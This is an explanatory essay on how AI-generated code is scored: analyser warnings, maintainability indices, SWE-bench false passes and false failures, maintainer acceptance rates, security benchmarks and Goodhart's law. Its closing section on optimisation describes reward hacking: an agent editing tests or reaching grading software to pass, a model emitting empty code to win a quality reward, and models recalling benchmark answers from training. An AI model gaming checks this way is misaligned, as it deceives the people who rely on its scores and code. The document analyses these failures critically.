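Comments have no effect on what a program does, but they can matter even more to its score. Radon, a widely used Python tool, adds up to 29 points to its maintainability index for them. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran Radon on 65,663 programs that 73 models had written for programming-contest problems. Among correct solutions to easy problems, OpenAI's o3 averaged 82 on the index and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65. Their programs were almost equal in length (12.3 and 12.8 lines of source code) and complexity (5.9 and 6.1), but o3 wrote 3.6 lines of comments per program and DeepSeek-R1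 wrote almost none.

None of these numbers depends on whether the code is correct. If the programmer swaps 400 and 100 in `is_leap`, the function wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years. Its complexity is still 3 and its index is still 69, because the two versions contain the same symbols.

Rule-checking analysers look for more specific problems, and their issue count is the number of places where the code breaks a rule. SonarQube's default set for Java has about 550 rules, according to *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025). SonarQube sorts violations into bugs, security vulnerabilities and code smells, which are signs of awkward structure such as duplicated or needlessly complicated code. It also gives each violation a severity. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) explains that severity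 reflects the effect on developers' productivity as well as on the program's behaviour, and that a duplicated block of code can rank as "major".

Some vendors reduce the violations to one number. CodeScene's CodeHealth score runs from 1 to 10 and combines the count and severity of the code smells in a file. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), by researchers at the company, lists 25 smells for Python and describes the score as intended to capture how hard the code is for people to understand. A score of 9 or more counts as healthy, and one below 4 triggers an alert.

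### Disagreement between analysers

Two analysers can produce very different results for the same code. Kadam cites a study in which Bandit, a security analyser for Python, flagged 28% to 46% of AI-generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same programs. A team could therefore make its code look much safer just by switching from Bandit to CodeQL.

A command in hysteria2, an open-source project, illustrates one reason for such differences. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a call, written by GitHub Copilot, that passes a fixed piece of text to the operating system's command shell. Calling the shell this way is dangerous if a user can influence the text, because an attacker could add commands. Bandit reports this risky pattern wherever it occurs, while CodeQL can trace data through a program and would normally report the call only if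 outside input could reach it. Neither tool measures how often an attack would succeed.

Analysers also miss many vulnerabilities. Kadam cites a test in which CodeQL detected 27 of 120 manually confirmed Java vulnerabilities. In another study, a tool for C and C++ flagged 52% of the code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant. A report with no warnings is therefore weak evidence that code is secure, and a long report may contain mostly false alarms.

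Even within one tool, a single rule can change a ranking. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran Pylint on 285,249 Python functions by human developers and on DeepSeek-Coder's version of each. The human code drew 429,247 warnings and DeepSeek-Coder's drew 319,643. But 202,259 of the human warnings came from a rule against using parts of a class whose names start with an underscore, which developers of large projects often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000 and DeepSeek-Coder's code looks worse.

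### Bigger files have more of everything

File size alone can make complexity and bug counts rise together. The findings of older research on human-written code depend heavily on whether a study controls for file size.

The best-known evidence in favour of complexity metrics comes from *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006), which studied defects found after the release of five Microsoft systems. In every system, some complexity metrics correlated with these defects, and models built from the metrics could predict which components were likely to have them. Post-release defects are a closer measure of reliability than analyser warnings are. However, no single set of metrics worked best for all five systems, so a threshold that works for one product may not work for another.

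In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) examined a large C++ telecommunications system. Several design metrics predicted which classes had faults, as in earlier studies, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size. Gil and Lalouche (2017) found a similar pattern across 26 metrics in *On the Correlation between Size and Metric Validity*. The more closely a metric correlated with size, the better it predicted outcomes such as bugs, and controlling for size tended to remove its predictive power.

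Rule violations predicted defects little better. *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?* (Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues, 2020) traced faults in 21 mature open-source Java projects back to the code changes that introduced them. Only 25 of the 202 SonarQube rules considered were linked to faults, and the links were fairly weak. Violations that SonarQube classified as bugs were generally not associated with faults.

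Nagappan's finding is still useful despite these results. A manager deciding where to send testers can use any metric that identifies the components with the most defects, even if it works only because it tracks size. But the same metric is poor evidence that one implementation is more reliable than another of the same length. It is also misleading when a large file is split in two, because the split lowers the complexity of each file without removing any faults.

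In a recent and much larger check, Improta and colleagues collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 open-source repositories. Three AI assistants each wrote a version of every function from the human author's description of what it does. The researchers then used Spearman's coefficient to correlate structural metrics with the number of analyser warnings, with and without adjusting for the number of lines. The results for human-written Java follow.

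| Metric | Correlation with warnings | After adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | About 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Nesting depth | About 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | About 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The usual adjustment is a partial correlation. Write *r* for the correlation between complexity and warnings, *s* for that between complexity and size, and *d* for that between size and warnings. If complexity mattered only through size, *r* would be about *s* × *d*. The partial correlation takes that product away and rescales what remains:

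(*r* − *sd*) / √((1 − *s*²)(1 − *d*²)).

In human-written Java, *d* was 0.55. If *s* was 0.76, for example, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between complexity and warnings. That accounts for most of the observed 0.49, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.13 after controlling for size.

Even the 0.13 may be too high, because some of the warnings being predicted were themselves warnings about complexity. The Java analyser's two most common complexity rules, which fire when a function is too complex, produced 28,500 of the 202,129 warnings, or 14%. The study also counted warnings, which it calls defects, rather than failures. It therefore shows that complexity does little to predict how many rules a piece of code breaks once its length is known. The evidence on real faults comes from the older studies, which cover less code.

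### Scores for AI-written code

Size had a similar effect on the correlations for OpenAI's models in the same study, but some correlations for the other assistants went the opposite way. After adjustment for size, DeepSeek-Coder's simpler Python code had more warnings about the design of functions, classes and objects, with a correlation of −0.45 between those warnings and Halstead volume. Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write short, unused, class-like scaffolding. Such code would score well on complexity despite the warnings.

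Simpler code did not consistently have fewer security warnings, which is another reason for caution. The models' code was simpler than the human code in both Java and C, with roughly half the lines and half the complexity per function overall, so it would get better complexity scores. Yet in Java, a security analyser flagged between 6.1% and 19.6% of the models' functions, compared with 3.0% of the human ones. In C, the human code had the most high-severity security warnings, 13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models.

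Broken code can also appear clean, because an analyser can't find problems in code it can't read. About 16% of the C functions from Qwen2.5-Coder were missing or malformed, which is partly why its code had the fewest total security warnings of the four sources compared.

The main comparison covers older models, but Claude Opus 4.8, released after the study, still produced code that triggered defect warnings on about two thirds of 600 tasks and security warnings on about one third. The researchers chose these tasks because they tend to produce such warnings, so the rates are higher than for ordinary code.

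Test results measure defects more directly than warnings do. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) asked four models to solve 85 small programming tasks in C#. They gave each of the 340 solutions a quality score based on complexity, nesting, coding style and other factors, and compared it with the share of tests the solution passed. The correlation was 0.075, which is not statistically significant, and they conclude that correctness and quality are independent.

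That conclusion goes further than the data. The models' average test scores were between 96% and 99%, and there were only 16 failures in the study. When nearly every solution is correct, a metric can't show much of a relation with correctness. Correctness is also one of the quality score's five components. GPT-4's quality score averaged 39.5 on tasks it solved and 22.4 on the six it failed, and the researchers interpreted the drop as a broad structural breakdown. But if those six solutions account for all the marks GPT-4 lost, about 10 points of the 17-point drop come from the correctness component.

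In the same study, when two models solved the same tasks, the complexity of their solutions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. A complex solution therefore often indicates a hard task. Hard tasks are also easier to get wrong, so difficulty can produce a correlation between complexity and failure, just as size does. A fair test would compare several solutions to the same task.

Sabra and colleagues at Sonar, which makes SonarQube, compared five models on 4,442 Java tasks. They report "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing code.

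| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Issues | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 7,225 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 6,576 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 5,476 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 5,159 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 3,903 | 32.5 |

Among these five models, those that passed more tests always had more issues in total but fewer per line. The pass rate correlates at 0.94 with the number of issues and at −0.89 with the number per 1,000 lines. Someone could use the same data to argue that better models write worse code or better code. The two measures differ because the models wrote different amounts of code: Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks.

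Sonar's own measure, issues per passing task, doesn't resolve this because it appears to divide all the issues, including those in failing code, by the pass rate times 4,442. The pass rate is also partly an extrapolation, since some of the tasks had no tests.

Studies commonly divide issue counts by code length. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) calls comparisons of raw counts misleading and reports bugs per 1,000 lines. This is reasonable for corpora of different sizes, but it favours wordy code. For the same problem, a 200-line solution with four issues has half the issue density of a 50-line solution with two. If each issue were equally likely to cause a failure, the longer program would fail more often.

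Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when problems got harder. Correct solutions by Qwen3-235B, one of the models, averaged 5.2 Pylint warnings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, while the number per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Correct solutions can also differ greatly in how many warnings they get. On hard problems, those by o3 averaged 10 warnings and those by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 59.

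The same study also has the best evidence that quality scores and correctness go together. Across all models and problems, programs that passed the tests had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than programs that failed, even though they were longer on average. On HumanEval, an older set of short problems, models that solved more problems also tended to write code with better maintainability scores. But passing programs had somewhat more comments, which raise Radon's Maintainability Index, and harder problems lead to both more failures and more issues. Neither comparison shows that, of two solutions to the same problem, the one with the better score is more likely to be right.

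### The cost and risk of later changes

The scores may be better at predicting what happens when somebody changes the code. Maintainers have to understand code to change it safely, and some evidence suggests that the scores reflect how hard it is to understand. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity, a complexity score that gives extra weight to nesting, correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how difficult they found it. Results were mixed on whether it correlated with how correctly they understood the code, and misunderstanding is what leads to new faults.

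CodeScene's researchers make a similar case for CodeHealth. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* describes earlier work in which the score matched human judgements of maintainability more closely than competing metrics or the average human expert did. That work compared the score with opinions, not bugs. In the paper's own 2026 study, language models restructured 5,000 Python files from programming contests and were more likely to preserve a file's behaviour if it had a good score. Broken behaviour after a change is a real failure, but these files are far from a typical product, and the researchers have a commercial interest in the result.

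In a study that Kadam cites, systems of several cooperating models wrote code with a high Maintainability Index, but the code lost correctness when the requirements changed. The index and cyclomatic complexity also moved in opposite directions, so a team would have reached different conclusions depending on which one it used.

Agents now make many of these later changes themselves. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on 36 problems with 196 stages in total, where each new stage adds to the agent's own earlier code. It tracked redundant code and "structural erosion", in which complexity becomes concentrated in parts of the program. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and redundancy in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and the human projects deteriorated less often and by less.

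SlopCodeBench measures failures as well as code structure. The best agent passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved a whole problem. The agents may have failed because decaying code becomes harder to extend, but the later stages may also have been harder in themselves. Instructions to write good code reduced the initial erosion and redundancy by up to a third but didn't slow the decay. A good initial quality score is therefore a poor predictor of the code's quality after an agent has extended it several times.

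The next two studies follow real projects, but both measured warnings rather than failures. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. This method compared the change in each project after adoption with the change over the same period in similar projects that adopted Cursor later or never. If warnings rose by 50 in the adopting projects and by 20 in the others, the estimated effect would be 30. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Development sped up considerably for a time after adoption, but the increases in analyser warnings and code complexity lasted.

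The Cursor study is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of AI-written and human-written code, because it accounts for differences that existed before adoption. It supports the claim that using Cursor led to more of the problems that code analysers flag. It doesn't show that users then encountered more failures, and the evidence on code size is a reason not to assume they did.

Liu and colleagues followed individual warnings over time. They identified 302,600 code changes, across 6,299 repositories, with an AI assistant listed as an author in the project's records. They ran analysers on the code before and after each change and kept the new warnings on lines the change had touched. They found 484,366 issues, 89.3% of them code smells. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one issue. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still in the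 latest version of the code.

A warning's survival is hard to interpret, because developers may have neglected a real problem or may have looked at the warning and judged it harmless. A warning can also disappear because somebody deleted the code for an unrelated reason. Because the study followed only changes with an AI author, its percentages don't show whether people would have introduced fewer issues.

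One of its examples does link a warning to a failure. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the constant. The program crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer didn't fix the mistake for more than three weeks. Pylint warns about undefined names, and such a warning nearly always means that the line will crash if it runs. Unused parameters, which were among the most common warnings about AI-written code in Improta's study, usually don't affect the result. A total that counts the two warnings equally hides the more serious one. Huang and colleagues found that the number of warnings in Pylint's "error" category, which covers definite coding mistakes, generally fell as models became more accurate, while style and structure warnings tended to rise. A team therefore learns more about present faults from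 reading the few warnings in the error category than from the overall score.

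## How much code that passes its tests is correct

A pass rate is more direct evidence than coverage or a code-quality score, and AI companies tend to quote one when they claim a new model programs well. But tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code, and researchers have measured how often each happens on the benchmarks that companies cite most.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a change that a project's maintainers merged to resolve an issue, such as a bug report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. It doesn't see the tests. The benchmark applies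 the patch and runs two sets of tests:

1. tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the patch resolves the issue;
2. tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch succeeds only if every test passes. Most of the tests in the first set came with the human fix, and the people who wrote them wanted to check that one fix. They had no reason to write tests that would separate every correct solution from every incorrect one.

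A false pass is a wrong solution that the tests accept. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, *x* and *y*. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then differed in length. The patch passed the benchmark's test, in which both inputs had missing values, but it raises an error when only *x* has them.

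A false failure is a correct solution that the tests reject. In a task from Pylint, the human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test has checked its work.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it made SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 it had software developers review 1,699 tasks and, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), filtered out 68.3% of them. The reviewers looked mainly for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests, which cause correct code to fail. Their screening did less to remove tasks whose tests were too lenient.

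### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers find false passes by applying a stricter check to code that has already passed its tests. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus added 80 times more tests and showed that the original ones were insufficient.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so the easiest way to check a patch more strictly is to run the rest of the project's own tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran them on 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 7.8% broke something that the human fix did not.

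A patch can also be wrong in ways that none of the developers' tests detect. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to generate tests on which the agent's patch and the human fix behave differently. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected points with real coordinates, reporting that the coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy then also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates.

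A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the 22 as wrong, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the undecided ones were wrong too, the figure would be more than a quarter.

Two other projects used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. It also found that the benchmark's software, which reads test results from a log, could misread a test whose output ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 patches in Verified that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passes.

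*SWE-ABS* searched harder for errors by adding tests in two stages. Its system first wrote tests for code that the human fix affects. Then a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and the system added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the expanded tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents as of December 2025.

| Extra check | Passing patches checked | Share rejected |
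|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*'s tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All the developers' tests, by Wang and colleagues | 877 | 7.8% |
| Developers' tests, PatchDiff and human judgement, by Wang and colleagues | 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| *SWE-ABS*'s tests, leaving out 53 tasks where they were too strict | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| *SWE-ABS*'s tests, after correcting those 53 tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The first and last rows cover the same patches, so a low false-pass rate may only mean that the patches weren't checked thoroughly. With the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

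The higher figures are also open to dispute, because all these studies ultimately judge patches against the human fix. One SWE-ABS test, for the web framework Django, rejects 25 patches because they fail when a database password is a number instead of text. The human fix converts the password to text, but according to the researchers' summary, the issue asks only for a different way of passing the password to another program. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether anyone is supposed to use a numeric password.

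*SWE-ABS* also supports the earlier finding that coverage guarantees only the first step in exposing a fault. The system's initial tests caught at least one false pass in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines they had missed raised the number to 198, and adding tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251.

### What maintainers would accept

A maintainer who reads a patch can notice problems that no test covers. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human patches without being told which were which, and either accepted each one or requested changes.

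The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the tasks were 95 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Except in a small side check, the maintainers saw only AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers differ in what they will accept, so METR treated 68% as the highest score a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

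The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's scores (standard error 2.7), with gaps ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. These averages imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about two in five of the AI patches that had passed, compared with two in three of the human patches. After adjustment, a little over four in ten passing AI patches fall short, which METR describes as roughly half.

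A rejection is evidence of unreliability only if the code does something wrong. METR asked the maintainers for the main reason for each rejection, and the first two of these three categories concern behaviour:

- the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs;
- the patch breaks other code;
- the code is of poor quality, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

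All three kinds of problem occurred in patches that passed the tests, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Because the 24.2 points include rejections for style, they don't measure how often passing code malfunctions. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% is a closer measure of that, though it concerns different agents.

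METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt per task and couldn't respond to a reviewer, though human contributors normally do. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change), so they may have missed some bugs. They may also have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged.

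The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its successors may do better. The gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the trend was no longer significant among only the models that were the best at their release. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that progress is fast enough to close even large gaps quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

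Merge records exist for newer models, but they are a poor substitute for independent review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. However, in a sample of 2,019 proposed changes, developers had merged 95% themselves. More than nine in ten changes were already being merged, so a better model had little room to raise the rate.

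### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI looked for false failures in the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task, for instance, describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

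The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a model often failed them. About 82 of those tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 may include more flawed ones. Earlier estimates were lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

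In METR's side check of 27 issues, only one had valid patches that failed the tests. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and METR didn't select it at random. If such failures are more common than METR assumed, its gap is somewhat too large, because maintainers would have accepted some of the patches it counted as rejected.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the best models solved 23% of the new benchmark's tasks when it appeared, compared with over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on its 731 public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups reviewed in more depth. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark),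 and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The company has some interest in this result, since its own models lose points on unfair tests.

Some of the broken tasks instead allow false passes, because their tests check too little. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A benchmark that is hard for models can still have weak tests. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

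Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, has estimated both error rates. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's graders are written by hand to check what a program does, regardless of how it is implemented. That should reduce both errors. However, Datacurve has a product to promote, and its estimates rely on a language model's judgments of correctness on only 30 tasks from each benchmark.

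### Why a pass rate is not a success rate

False passes raise a score and false failures lower it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 10 of its correct solutions and accept 10 of its wrong ones. Its score is 70%, the same as the share it solved, but a team that merged every passing patch would merge one wrong patch for every six correct ones.

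More generally, let *c* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *g* the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and *f* the share of right solutions that they reject. The expected score is

*s* = *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*g*,

and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

If Datacurve's figures are the values of *g* and *f*, a score of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro means the agent really solved about 61% of the tasks. If the tests instead accepted 30% of wrong solutions and rejected 5% of right ones, the same score would mean the agent really solved about 31%.

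The figures in the table of rejected patches are shares of the passing patches, whereas *g* is a share of the wrong ones, so they can't be used in place of *g*. If an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and the tests accept half of its 10 wrong solutions, *g* is 50%, but only 5 of the 95 passing patches are wrong. An agent that solves more tasks therefore has a smaller share of wrong patches among its passing ones, even if the tests are equally weak.

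The formula also assumes the error rates are the same for every agent, and recent scores suggest they aren't. With Datacurve's rates, even a perfect agent would score only 76% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the best score is 80.3%. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative, or some models may have information about the tests that isn't in the task descriptions.

Kadam reports that the leading system had passed 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, or 485 of 500. If about 82 tasks have serious flaws, that system must have passed at least 67 of them. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable solver, but an agent can pass one by using the wrong approach, guessing what the tests require, or remembering the answer. All the models that OpenAI tested for memorization could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from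 some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

A near-perfect score on Verified also reflects a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain report that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, nearly half come from Django, and the selection process favoured clearly described problems. At a score of 97%, only 15 unsolved tasks remain to separate the best systems, and some of those tasks may be flawed. Such a score gives little information about how a model handles large changes, vague requirements or private code it has never seen, and none about faults the tests miss.

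### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Functional tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss the many security faults in which it also does something it shouldn't. Suppose an agent writes a web page that shows customers their invoices. A test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice and checks the total. The page passes even if changing the number in the URL reveals somebody else's invoice, because the test doesn't check for that.

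BaxBench, a benchmark for the server side of web applications, runs real attacks on programs that models have written. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's functionally correct programs. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than an analyser's warning because it shows that the fault is exploitable. The true share of vulnerable programs may be higher, since the benchmark includes only the attacks its designers thought of.

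SusVibes tested coding agents on tasks from real software projects and found that most of the functionally correct solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. When Kadam ran the benchmark with current models, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the SusVibes result because it is a share of all tasks, not just those solved correctly. Security improved with capability across the 13 models Kadam compared.

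The usual calculation of reliability understates the risk from these faults because it weights each fault by how often ordinary use triggers it. Perhaps one customer in a million would mistype a web address and see another customer's invoice, but an attacker who discovers the fault can request every invoice in turn.

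## What happens when a system is optimised on the metric that scores it

Optimising a system on a metric can exploit the metric's weaknesses, much as an attacker searches for the rare input that breaks a program. A developer who trains a model to pass tests, or who generates many programs and keeps the one with the best score, is searching for high scores, and some high scores come from faults in the metric rather than from good code.

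Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, in a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Each has a counterpart in programming:

- **Regressional:** The metric tracks quality imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Of 16 patches, the one that passes the most tests may owe part of its lead to the inputs the tests happen to use.
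- **Extremal:** Optimisation leads to extreme scores, where the usual relation no longer holds. Shorter functions tend to have fewer bugs, but the shortest function of all is an empty one.
- **Causal:** The metric and quality share a cause, so raising the metric alone doesn't raise quality. Careful teams may have both high coverage and few bugs, but adding tests without assertions raises only the coverage.
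- **Adversarial:** An agent manipulates the metric itself, for example by editing a test so that it passes.

Code-quality metrics can reward empty code. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells. In another study, a model trained with a reward for code quality alone learned to produce empty code or comments.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

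The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model makes *n* attempts at a task and the developer keeps the one that scores highest on a metric. Let *M* be an attempt's score and *Q* its true quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

*Q* = *rM* + √(1 − *r*²) *ε*,

where *ε* is random variation unrelated to *M*. Choosing the highest *M* has no effect on *ε*, which averages zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore

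*r* × (expected highest *M* among *n* attempts).

The highest score among 16 attempts averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If *r* is 0.3, the true quality of the attempt with that score averages 0.3 × 1.77, or 0.53, standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a perfect metric would give an average of 1.77, so selecting with this one gives 30% of the possible gain. The selected attempt is worse than an average attempt about 29% of the time.

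The relevant correlation is across attempts at the same task by the same model, and it may be much lower than the correlations researchers report across models. For example, among tests written by a single model, coverage usually correlated with bug detection at less than 0.2. If *r* were 0.2, the attempt with the highest coverage out of 16 would average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in bug detection.

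*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a developer can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In this example, the developer would multiply the winner's score by 0.3 before relying on it. More attempts still help, though with diminishing returns.

This mild result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very high true quality, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores, in which case choosing the highest score does harm.

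A rare exploit has a similar effect. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets the maximum score through a mistake in the tests, although its true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. The other attempts follow the formula, with *r* = 0.3.

| Attempts | Winner's score, no exploits | Winner's true quality, no exploits | Winner's true quality, one exploit in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
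| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −1.54 |

A set of 16 attempts includes an exploit 1.6% of the time, and a set of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time. When an exploit is present, it gets the highest score. A team that tried the metric on 16 attempts would find it useful and have little warning that it would usually select an exploit from 1,000.

An agent can do worse than either calculation predicts, because both assume that the metric doesn't affect the attempts. An agent that runs the tests and reads the failures can fit its code to those tests. If it can also change the tests or reach the grading software, it can raise *M* without changing *Q*, and *r* then no longer describes how the two are related.

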